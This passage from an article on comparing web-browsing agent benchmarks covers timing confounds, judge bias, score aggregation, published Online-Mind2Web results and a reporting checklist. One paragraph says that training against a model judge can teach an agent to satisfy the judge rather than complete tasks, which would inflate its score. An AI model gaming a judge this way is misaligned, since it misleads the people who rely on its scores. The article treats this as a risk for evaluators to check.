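Repeating runs can't correct for testing the models at different times. Suppose GPT-5.5 ran on a day when three sites were down, and would otherwise have passed three of the 23 tasks that only Fable solved. The true split would be 20 to 11, with a gap of 9 points and $p$ of about 0.15. Five GPT-5.5 runs on that day would fail the same three tasks every time and make the wrong gap look more certain. Interleaving the models' runs and spreading the repeats over several days fixes this.

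The judge can cause the same kind of error. EverydayBench graded one set of 77 runs five times, and the average score varied by less than a point. However, a judge that consistently favours one model could give equally stable scores.

When tasks are scored from 0 to 100, the tester also has to decide in advance how to combine the scores. In one of Zunic's examples, Claude Opus beat Grok on 44 tasks by an average of 12.3 points and lost to it on 28 by an average of 26.7, so Grok has the higher average score despite winning fewer tasks. Zunic trusts the number of wins, arguing that a 90-point gap on a single task is nearly always a mistake by the judge, but checking those tasks by hand would be safer. The exact test on the number of wins gives $p$ of about 0.08, so neither model has a clear lead even by that measure.

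### Comparing published Online-Mind2Web scores

Microsoft, Ai2 and Browser Use published results on Online-Mind2Web in 2026. The Microsoft row comes from Lu and colleagues. Ai2's score and judge come from Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), an AI-written summary of *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026), which announced Ai2's family of browsing models. Browser Use's result comes from Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*.

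| Publisher | Model | Harness | Judge | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | GPT-5.4 | Webwright | the benchmark's default automatic judge | spring 2026 | 86.7% |
| Microsoft | Claude Opus 4.7 | Webwright | the same | spring 2026 | 84.7% |
| Ai2 | MolmoWeb 2 27B | MolmoWeb 2, a visual web agent | GPT-6 Luna | December 2026 | 75.3% |
| Browser Use | bu-max | Browser Use Cloud | its own, built on Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | March 2026 | 97% |

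Only the two Microsoft scores share a harness, a judge and a date. They differ by six of the 300 tasks, or 2 points, which is within the unpaired margin of error of 5.6 points, so they don't show which model is better. Pairing the results by task could narrow that margin. Each model also had instructions from the harness to save screenshots of the critical moments for the judge, so a model that is good at choosing its evidence may have had an advantage.

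Ai2's score can be compared with the others in its own list, which include GLM-5.3-Flash at 70.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 65.8%, to the extent that the harness and dates match. With 300 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 points. MolmoWeb's lead over GLM is within that margin, and its lead over Claude is outside it. Ai2 trained MolmoWeb 2 by letting it attempt tasks on real websites while a model judged each attempt. This can teach a model to satisfy a judge as well as to complete tasks. If the test judge has weaknesses similar to those of the training judge, MolmoWeb's score will be too high compared with those of models that had no such training.

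Browser Use's 97% can't be compared with the score in any other row because it comes from a new judge. Müller argues that the original judge works from screenshots and treats data that an agent collected with code as made up. That is a good reason to use a new judge, but part of the lead over older systems may come from the change. Rosset and colleagues found that changing the judge lowered GPT-5's score on Online-Mind2Web from 62.0% to 48.6%. That drop of 13.4 points is larger than the 10-point difference between Browser Use and Microsoft.

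Müller also states that Browser Use kept all 300 tasks. A score of 97% means only nine failures, which is surprisingly few for live tasks that were about a year old. It is therefore worth checking how the judge treated tasks that no longer worked, which readers can do because Browser Use published its prompts, results and verdicts. An independent group could also grade those runs and Microsoft's with the same judge, which would remove one of the differences between them.

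Claude Opus 4.6 scores 65.8% in Ai2's list and 86% in Müller's, where it ran in a harness called ABP. The 20-point difference could come from the harness, the judge, the date or all three. Steel, which sells cloud browsers, advises readers of its list of published scores, *Online Mind2Web*, to compare automatic scores only when the judge, the logs or screenshots, and the result of every task are public.

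Browser Use's *Benchmarks* labels some rivals' shopping scores as self-graded and notes that the graders differ. It also gives the results of both runs of its test of which browsers get past sites' blocking. One company's browser got in on 83% of visits in one run and 77.5% in the other, enough to change its place in the ranking.

### What a report should state

For others to repeat a result, or to judge how far to discount it, a report should give:

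- the exact model version, its reasoning effort, and the harness with its browsing tool and limits
- the dates and country of the runs, and whether the models ran side by side
- the task list, with every task that the tester changed or dropped and the reason
- the treatment of blocked pages, time-outs, refusals and leaked answers
- the judge's model and prompt, and the evidence it received
- the share of failures the judge passed and of successes it rejected, measured separately for each model on runs that people graded
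- the number of runs per task, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt
- the result of every task for every model, with the logs if possible
- the gap between models with its paired margin
- any stake the tester has in the model, the harness or the judge
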